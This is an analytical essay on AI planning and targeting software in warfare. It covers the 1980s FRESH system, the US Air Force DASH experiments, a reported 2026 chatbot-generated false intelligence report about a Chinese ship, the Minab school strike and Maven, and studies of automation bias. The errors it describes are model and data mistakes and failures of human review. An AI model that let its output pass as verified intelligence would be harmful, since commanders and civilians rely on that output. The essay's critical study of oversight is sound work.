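DARPA's carrier project soon split into parts. Fleet Command Center Battle Management was for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, and Carrier Battle Group Battle Management was for ships at sea. According to the Good Science Project, the Navy had a test bed working near the headquarters by March 1986. It received the same live data as the headquarters, but engineers isolated it so that its mistakes could not affect real operations. Officers tried the software and told the developers what to change. By 1987, the software could cut tasks that had taken fifteen hours to as little as 90 minutes.

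The first program in the test bed, the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH), was for scheduling ships and replacing those that could no longer do their jobs, not for planning battles (Sherwood, 1988, *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)*). When a ship reported a fault, FRESH compared the ship's readiness with a threshold set by the staff and raised an alert if it fell short. An officer could then ask for replacements. FRESH was meant to rank the candidates, explain the ranking, and list the operations each ship would miss if diverted. Sherwood, a naval officer, watched FRESH do in minutes what had taken the staff several hours, and recommended it for the Atlantic Fleet as well.

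Sherwood also found serious gaps. The database assumed that every ship in a class carried the same equipment as the first one built. The Navy's parts centre estimated that, five years after construction of a class began, later ships shared at most half of the first ship's equipment. FRESH might therefore recommend a ship for a radar it did not carry. The ship's crew would probably point out the mistake, but if the database omitted a radar that a ship did carry, FRESH would leave a suitable ship off its list.

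FRESH considered only American ships as replacements. The Atlantic Fleet's commander also led NATO forces, and his headquarters wanted allied ships added. Staff set thresholds only for a ship's primary missions, though they could have set them for secondary missions as well. The alerts showed that something was wrong with a ship but not what. Developers found it nearly impossible to test the program fully, because users could ask a practically unlimited number of questions. When an answer was wrong, the developers had trouble telling whether the fault lay in the program or the data, which almost doubled the time it took to fix.

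Developers of other Strategic Computing software were more confident. A General Electric researcher told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that his program, Lotto, could consider "almost everything that will have a bearing in a battle". FRESH had live data from a fleet but still lacked a reliable record of the equipment each ship carried.

The seagoing system went aboard a ship for testing in early 1986 and on a six-month deployment later that year. The Good Science Project reports that it impressed the Navy in fleet exercises but could not run in real time. Slow planning matters much more in a battle than in scheduling. A replacement ship may take days to arrive, so a 90-minute calculation adds little delay. But if a program takes ten minutes to plan an air defence, an aircraft flying at 250 m/s covers 150 km before the plan is ready. Most of the developers at Carnegie Mellon also lacked security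 clearances, so they had to work with made-up data and gave the Navy a new version to try twice a year.

### The DASH experiments of 2025

The US Air Force has tested newer planning software in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and a team of military programmers build tools for one part of battle management, and crews try them in simulated fights. In the first round, crews ran a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov (2025). Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the service's claim that AI made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes. Because crews used the prototypes second, some of the gain may have come from practice.

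DASH 2 covered the step the Air Force calls "match effectors", choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a given target. This is similar to the weapon assignment problem on a warship. Seven teams took part, and their developers first watched crews work without help. According to the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the machines responded in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, and were about as accurate.

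Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the program, was more cautious. He told reporters that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software ten in roughly eight seconds, but that some of the software's plans were not completely viable. One proposed using infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. This looks more like an omission than a made-up fact, because the program did not account for the weather, although TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* classes such errors as hallucinations. Claude blamed the two-week development time, which was too short for all the necessary checks.

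Claude's remarks and the official account can both be true if people made errors about as often as the software. Henley adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

The published speed gains vary widely. Breaking Defense calculated that the software was 400 times as fast per plan. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes the program's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that it made recommendations 16 times as fast. The two figures probably measure different things. The practical gain depends on how long people need to check the plans.

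Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 30 seconds each, an officer would need two and a half hours to review the solutions to one problem. The tools ranked their recommendations, so a busy officer would probably read only the top few.

The top score becomes less trustworthy as the software compares more plans, because there is a greater chance that one plan's score has a large error in its favour. Suppose that all the plans are equally good, and that their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five points. On average, the top plan out of three will look about 4 points better than it is, and the top plan out of 300 about 14 points better. A wide search is still worthwhile when the plans differ in quality, but the top score should be reduced by more to correct for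 this error.

DASH 3, held in autumn 2025, required more complete plans. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were viable.

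### How fair was the comparison?

Comparing the 97% with the 48% favours the software, because the 97% comes from the best of several tools, picked after the results were known, while the 48% describes people in general. If seven equally good tools each wrote 30 plans with a true success rate of 85%, the best of them would probably score about 93% by luck. This effect is far too small to explain a gap of 49 points, but a typical tool may well have scored below 97%. Henley gives no figures for the other tools.

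The problems were also outside the participants' normal training. Ohlund told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, that this was deliberate and that the organisers also put people under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems involved other services too. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual data.

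Neither the people nor the software's developers had seen the scenario before. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. Forgetting is a real weakness, and staffs in real wars also face unfamiliar problems, so the 48% is informative about people facing a new situation. It is a poor estimate of how an experienced joint staff would do.

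The quoted planning time of less than a minute excludes the work of preparing the inputs. The company that developed the best tool had put the briefing's data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a war, somebody would have to repeat some of that work whenever the forces or the orders changed.

The Air Force, which has an interest in the program's success, judged the plans itself. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the criteria for viability or says whether the judges knew which plans came from machines. Researchers had tested CADET more strictly. They gave nine judges, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, plans in the same visual style without revealing who or what had written them. Staff teams had spent about 16 person-hours on each plan. CADET needed less than two minutes of computing, and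 a retired officer then spent about 20 minutes reviewing and lightly editing each plan. The judges' average grades for the staff and CADET plans showed no statistically significant difference.

A viable plan may still achieve its aim wastefully, and its legality needs a separate check, which is one reason researchers test language models on the law of war. The simulation also could not fully include weather, the factor behind Claude's example, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, but that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps that the Air Force lists for producing an executable plan.

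DASH 3 is good evidence that software can draft usable plans quickly from carefully prepared data, but much weaker evidence that the software would beat trained staff working on familiar problems with their own data.

### Linking the tools together

In May 2026, the Air Force tried a chain of tools in an experiment called MASH (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The first recommended actions crews could take against a target, the second ranked the capabilities best suited to each action, and the third added supporting forces to build a course of action. Companies could swap their tools in and out because the Air Force Research Laboratory had built software to pass data between them.

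When planning tools run in a chain, any of them can omit a good option. If the first tool does not list "keep watching" as an action, the second will not search for a drone to do it, and the third cannot include it in a plan. Errors also compound. If each tool is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. This is a large improvement, although the team had also had a week of practice. Henley reports that the plans improved in the second week but gives no figure for how many were viable. The analysis was still under way two months after the experiment, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

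A Space Force member led a crew in another DASH round later in 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the rules of engagement changed during the scenarios, the situation that had worried commanders in 1983. Ohlund said the problems were ambiguous and had no perfect answer. Henley gives no speed or viability figures. Viability would be a less useful measure for such problems anyway, because experienced officers may disagree about the right trade-off.

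In its 2016 budget plans, the U.S. Navy described similar software called Maritime Tactical Command and Control, a set of applications meant to give commanders at sea and ashore automated support for planning and decisions. An Air Force officer called the MASH tools "directly translatable" to the Navy, Marine Corps and Army. FRESH is a reason for caution about that claim. Sherwood estimated that adapting its output for the move from the Pacific to the Atlantic Fleet would take at least nine months, even though the move required no new kinds of input data.

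### Wider or narrower choice

People narrow their choices too, which is a strong argument for planning software. Without help, the DASH 2 crews came up with three options in 16 minutes. A tired staff may settle on whatever worked last time, and an air specialist may never think of jamming a radar instead of bombing it. In Ohlund's example, a bomber can approach a target from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for tankers, jammers and escorts. Software can work out all of these options and keep several ready as the situation changes. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began DASH 3 as a sceptic, described some of the results as "80% solutions" that gave her crew a good starting point. If the software drafts routes and fuel plans, officers have more time to consider whether they are attacking the right target.

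But a starting point can limit what people consider. Officers who receive an attack plan that is 80% right may spend their time improving it and never discuss a blockade. Ten versions of one strike give a commander less choice than three separate plans to strike, blockade or wait. The published DASH results give the number of plans and their viability, but not how much the plans differ. Every headquarters that uses the same software could also miss the same options. An enemy who worked out which plans the software tends to propose could prepare for them, as they could for a vehicle that always takes the best-scoring path.

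Both effects can occur in the same system, because software can widen the search for routes and weapons while narrowing the range of aims. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle management programs, favoured starting with limited uses, where operators can tell roughly what a good answer looks like. *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (Fletcher, 2025) describes another trial by the unit that hosts DASH. The trial team found that people's intuition and experience complemented the machine's output, and used people's more accurate answers to improve the algorithms.

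Designers could show how the software narrowed the options by displaying the best plan of each kind and the rules that excluded the others. If the display for the island problem included the line "Waiting for fog: excluded, ship must leave on day one", an officer could ask who had set that limit and whether it still applied.

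## How a wrong fact travels through intelligence and targeting software

Planning software like the DASH tools starts from targets that other people and programs have already picked. Those targets come from databases, satellite images and written reports, but a commander may see only a symbol and a label on a map. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces acted on two labels that were reportedly wrong. One led them to launch aircraft to support the boarding of a Chinese ship, and the other led to a missile strike on a school.

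### How records become a target list

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's reporting, Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data inputs and supports work from targeting to command and control. Many of its details are secret, but software of this kind has to do roughly the following:

1. It reads in records, such as a database of military sites, satellite images and analysts' reports.
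2. It works out which records describe the same object. For buildings it can compare coordinates, though two neighbouring buildings may end up sharing one entry.
3. It gives each object a type, such as barracks or radar. The type may come from the database or from a learned model that has examined the images.
4. It selects the objects that suit the commander's aim and ranks them.
5. It passes the top of the list, with a summary of each target, to the people who review it.

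Suppose a record began in 2016 as "probably an ammunition store, according to one informant". The software requires a type, so it keeps "ammunition store" and drops "probably". To protect the informant, their details stay in a separate system. In 2024 a clerk corrects a spelling mistake, and the "last updated" date changes to 2024. The record now looks recent and certain to a reviewer, although nobody has checked the building for eight years.

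Losing the source also makes it hard to count evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that the building is an ammunition store, and a source that is right 80% of the time reports that it is. The chance rises to 80%. A second, independent source of the same quality would raise it to 94%. If the second report only repeats the first, the chance stays at 80%, but software with no record of the sources will count two confirmations.

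Records also go out of date. If 1% of military sites change use each year, about 68 out of 1,000 records will be wrong after seven years, even if all were right at the start. Many of those sites may be empty, but some could be homes or clinics.

US target lists still depend on MIDB, a database from the 1980s that people often update by hand. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also uses it for no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. A single wrong entry can therefore put a school on a target list as a barracks and leave it off the no-strike list. MIDB's replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

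Outdated intelligence data was a problem before the AI was introduced. In the mid-2010s, some of the data on places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, intelligence staff took more than a year to update critical information on several thousand targets there.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated through the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident that September in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

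The Israeli news site Ynetnews relays the account of CNN's sources. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft took off. Officials discovered the mistake only then, when they examined the report closely.

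The account rests on anonymous sources, four of whom described the advanced preparations. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. One source called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may not matter much, since a former senior official described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

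Nobody has published the chatbot's reasoning, but one plausible cause is that many goods have both civilian and nuclear uses. Vacuum pumps, for example, are useful for enriching uranium and for packaging food, and a language model can easily write a convincing explanation of why a shipment of them is suspicious.

Even an accurate tool will raise many false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a chatbot flags 99% of shipments that contain nuclear weapon parts and only 1% of those that don't. If one shipment in 10,000 contains such parts, only about 1% of the flagged shipments do. If the analyst already had grounds to think there was a 1 in 100 chance that this ship was carrying them, a flag would raise that chance to about 50%. That might justify asking more questions, but it is weak grounds for boarding a Chinese ship.

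People could have stopped the error at several points.

| Point | What happened | What could have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The analyst gave the chatbot intelligence about the manifest | Asking what else the goods could be for |
| Answer | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | Checking the answer against the manifest with a nuclear specialist |
| Formatting | AI turned the finding into a standard report | A line stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo and how far anyone had confirmed it |
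| Release | The analyst circulated the report | A second analyst reading the original intelligence first |
| Planning | Staff prepared to intercept the ship | Asking the command in Hawaii whether its intelligence supported the finding |
| Launch | Aircraft took off | A rule requiring independent confirmation before take-off |
| Final check | Officials examined the report and found the mistake | This check worked |

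The formatting step was probably the most harmful. The standard format made the chatbot's answer look like the work of someone who had weighed the sources, so officers had less reason to ask where the finding came from. If the analyst had forwarded the answer as it was, readers would have known to be careful.

Intelligence officers could make this mistake without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, discussed the case with Keating for *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (2026). She said bad intelligence officers have always left out how uncertain their data was and where it came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder for them to see where the data came from.

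The final check would probably catch the next false report too if it was routine, but it might not if it depended on a lucky question from one sceptical officer. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits more experienced analysts with catching the error, while Keating writes that CNN's report does not explain how anyone discovered it. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. One source said that this was not the only such error.

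In this case, the error began in the model. The report's format then hid it, and human checkers did not catch it until the aircraft were in the air. No public evidence shows that the manifest data was wrong.

### What is established about the Minab strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a US Tomahawk, a missile that Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that new walls and entrances separated the school from the compound by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

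The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

The death toll is uncertain, but all of the following counts include at least 120 children. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). In June, the Los Angeles Times estimated that 120 children and nearly 200 people had died. Its September estimate was at least 123 children among more than 150 dead. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons’ Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn*.

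Most of what is known about why US forces chose the school comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen people, so its account is fairly strong. Many other outlets repeated that account, but repeating a claim doesn't confirm it, either in the news or in an intelligence database.

### How the school stayed in the database

The targeting database reportedly still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the database. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that other reviews of the building followed over the next few years, but nobody corrected the entry.

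The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using images seven years out of date. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that the images did not show the school. Their age does not fully explain this, because pictures taken in 2019 should have shown the walls and the football pitch. The images may have been taken long before someone added them to the system, or they may have been too coarse to show what the building had become.

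CNN's sources described a different failure. They said that databases contained warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings to approve targets quickly. If that is right, people could see that the information was old and went ahead anyway. Linking the databases might have preserved the analyst's remark from 2019, but it would not have stopped a commander who was willing to ignore a warning. It is unclear whether the school's entry carried such a warning.

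Commanders can also order target vetting, in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a target is. US doctrine makes vetting optional, but a former senior intelligence official called skipping it for the opening day of a campaign "unthinkable". US Central Command, which ran the strikes, reportedly vetted targets before the war. Either the vetting missed the school or the school was never vetted. Central Command's civilian-harm team, which had shrunk from ten people to one, did not review the site either.

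### Maven's part in the strike

Staff entered the school into Maven under its old label, along with many other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but people involved in the inquiry said much of the work took several minutes with Maven. US forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

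According to an article on the defence site War on the Rocks, this pace left roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That is the average interval between strikes, not the time anyone spent on a target. Staff had prepared the list beforehand, and many people can work at once. Fifty teams dividing 1,000 targets over 24 hours would each have had 72 minutes per target.

Officials said the order for a massive opening attack left less time to finalise targets. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that hitting planned targets is different from responding to an attack. Planners who choose the opening day of a war can usually give themselves another hour, unlike an Aegis crew facing a missile.

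Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials involved in the inquiry. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

Both accounts may be true. If Maven had no function for finding old intelligence, it could have worked as specified while its users took the absence of a warning to mean that the target was sound. Their mistake would be automation bias in response to a missing signal, as on the Gettysburg. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users of such tools often come to expect things that the contract does not cover.

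The role of Claude, the language model made by the US company Anthropic, is even less clear. According to War on the Rocks, Maven ran Claude during the war and helped generate and prioritise targets, but nobody has published which of those tasks Claude performed. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. More than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives had asked the Pentagon in March what part AI, including Maven, played in identifying the school. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing its inquiry.

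The known error about the school was in the data, and human checks failed to correct it for years. Maven then helped staff turn the old entry into a recommended target much faster. The display format may also have contributed if reviewers could not see the entry's age on their screens, but the Pentagon has not disclosed whether they could. There is no public evidence that a model misidentified the school as a barracks from imagery.

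### The unpublished inquiry

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The inquiry began in March, and investigators submitted their report in April. In July, lawmakers demanded the report's release, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

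CNN reported the same month that nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which intelligence analysts combine images and other evidence to establish what a strike did. A US official said the inquiry was supposed to replace this stage and the two could not run at the same time, but another source said they could have.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence, a finding the US government rejected. Three senior Democratic senators asked for independent investigations of the ship incident and the school strike, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They also asked whether AI-enabled targeting had led to other serious failures that the public had not heard about.

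Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

The investigators had access to targeting records, messages and computer logs, so they may be able to establish who saw which warning and when. War on the Rocks describes an earlier case in which reviewers reconstructed what analysts had seen and assumed before a mistaken US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Reviewers can do the same for software only if it records which data it used and how it ranked the targets.

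### The changes to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many errors they had found or missed.

Such a check can compare only the records it has access to. If the analyst's remark from 2019 were still in an unconnected tool, the new functions could not find it. They might still detect a football pitch in a recent image, or a school on a public map. Some targeting experts favour automatic checks against sites such as Google Maps, and the Pentagon announced a similar project in June. But public maps contain errors, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school.

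Automatic checks also create work for people. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that a check flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. It will produce 114 flags, 16 of them for wrong targets. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 28.5 hours, which several analysts could manage in a day. The four errors it misses may become harder to catch, because reviewers know the software checked those targets and found nothing. Commanders in a hurry could also bypass the new flags, as they reportedly bypassed the old ones.

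### Lavender

The reported errors in Israel's Lavender system were in the model's output. The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that the military used Lavender early in the Gaza war to identify suspected Hamas members as bombing targets. According to Keating's summary of that report, the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time, and personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for its choices.

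The Israeli military disputed this in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. On that description, the quality of the data and of the analysts' work matters more than any model. *+972*'s account instead implies that the model made the errors and human reviewers failed to catch them. If reviewers approve every name on a list that is 10% wrong, 10% of the approved targets are wrong.

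## When a person can catch the machine's error

To review a system's recommendations properly, a person needs time to check each one, evidence from outside the system, the skill to judge that evidence, and the authority to reject a recommendation without being penalized.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, cite Sterz and colleagues' similar list of requirements for civilian AI. In Sterz and colleagues' account, an effective overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (which an exhausted or drunk overseer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly.

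### What a reviewer needs

If a headquarters made 1,000 targeting decisions in 24 hours, roughly the pace of US strikes on the first day of the Iran war, one team would have 1.44 minutes for each decision. Ten teams dividing the work would have 14.4 minutes. If it took five minutes to open a recent satellite image and ten to reach the analyst who wrote the original report, one team would not have time for either check, and ten teams would fall just short of the 15 minutes needed for both. With eight-hour shifts, the headquarters would need thirty teams to keep ten on duty.

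People who are short of time may still try to check everything. Faas and colleagues gave four groups of three specialists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. The specialists knew the subject and had a sample solution. Many went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred learning the system's weak points or concentrating on borderline cases. The study recorded their experiences but did not measure which method caught more errors. Checking only borderline cases would miss an error recorded as certain, such as a school that the database lists as a barracks.

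To see why independent evidence is important, suppose that 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The catch rates in this table are illustrative.

| Review | Errors stopped | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with independent evidence, who catches 60% | 30 | 20 |
| One reviewer with only the system's own data, who catches 10% | 5 | 45 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 60%, working independently | 42 | 8 |
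| One reviewer who notices 60% but challenges only half of those | 15 | 35 |

A reviewer with only the system's data can still catch contradictions, such as a barracks with coordinates in the sea. A second reviewer helps a great deal, but only if they repeat the check. If they rely on the first reviewer's signature instead, 20 errors remain.

The last row shows the effect of a penalty for refusing. With ten teams on duty, a query that lasts 45 minutes takes up the time needed for about three other targets. An officer whose commander counts the targets processed each shift therefore has a reason to ignore a doubt.

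Skill affects both how many errors a reviewer catches and how many good recommendations they reject. In the aircraft-identification experiments described below, young members of the public got 52% of the practice questions right and US officer cadets got 77%. Suppose people with these scores reviewed the 1,000 recommendations, and each was as accurate on right recommendations as on wrong ones. The reviewer with 52% accuracy would catch 26 errors but reject 456 good recommendations. The one with 77% accuracy would catch 38 or 39 errors and reject about 220. Rejecting a correct recommendation to shoot down an incoming missile could be as deadly as approving a wrong target.

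### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a system's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the system is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* gives the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, but it is a poor one, because Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner.

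Reliable software can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

Better software can still reduce the total number of errors, if it improves enough. In the example above, a reviewer who catches 60% of 50 errors leaves 20. If the reviewer stops checking after an update, an update that cuts the software's errors to 10 leaves 10, but one that only halves them leaves 25.

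### The aircraft experiments

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly obscured aircraft.

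In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in training, and whether its advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate background, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Participants also changed their answers more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice.

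This curve shows how much people relied on advice, not how well they used it. The advice was right or wrong at random, so changing an answer could correct a mistake or introduce one. Participants had averaged only 53% correct during practice, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to listen to an adviser. The top end of the curve is also probably based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions about AI correctly.

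In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the comparison group.

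Judging by the totals, these figures appear to be percentages of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was correct. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, according to the paper's statistical model.

The 44.4% figure probably overstates the cadets' stubbornness. The paper appears to count a cadet as rejecting correct advice even when the cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. The cadets received correct AI advice in roughly 258 of the easier rounds and kept their answers in 229. If they started with the right answer 77% of the time, as in practice, they began about 59 of these rounds with a wrong answer and corrected about 29. By this rough estimate, they accepted about half of the corrections they needed.

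The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, 8.5% of the time compared with 4.6%. The paper treats this as a sign of well-judged trust. A good test record is a sensible reason to trust a real system, but the adviser described that way here was no more accurate than the other. The description alone made the cadets more willing to follow it, and a manufacturer's sales material might have the same effect.

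It is unclear why the cadets did better. The paper suggests that military education and training in AI helped, but it did not test this by training some cadets and not others. The public had taken the survey three years earlier. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, although the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. The experiment did not test errors of omission. The results are encouraging evidence about future officers, but an officer tired from a long shift might do much worse.

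### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005) put the number of coalition flights at 41,000, so the batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. But because there were so few missiles to fire at, two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, were against allied aircraft.

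The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the Royal Air Force inquiry's finding that, as the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery's IFF query got no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

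The computer's criteria were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The airmen could use the procedure for aircraft with failed IFF only if they knew about the failure. Nobody had loaded the battery with the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

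The lack of an IFF reply probably seemed to confirm that the object was a missile. But the computer also used the lack of a reply to classify objects, so treating it as confirmation counted the same evidence twice. The crew needed information from another source, such as a wider radar picture or a list of returning flights.

The crew had about one minute according to the British inquiry, but less than 10 seconds according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. They may have started counting at different points. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

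After this accident, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April, a US Navy F/A-18 was flying back to its carrier over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account, in which a Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and decided that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the others seem more certain. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

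John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, gives a different explanation in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). He writes that radar interference had created a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the supposed missile and found the F/A-18.

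If Hawley is right, the second look failed because the order meant to give people time to decide was in practice an order to fire. The second battery's report may not have been independent evidence either, since the same interference could have misled both batteries.

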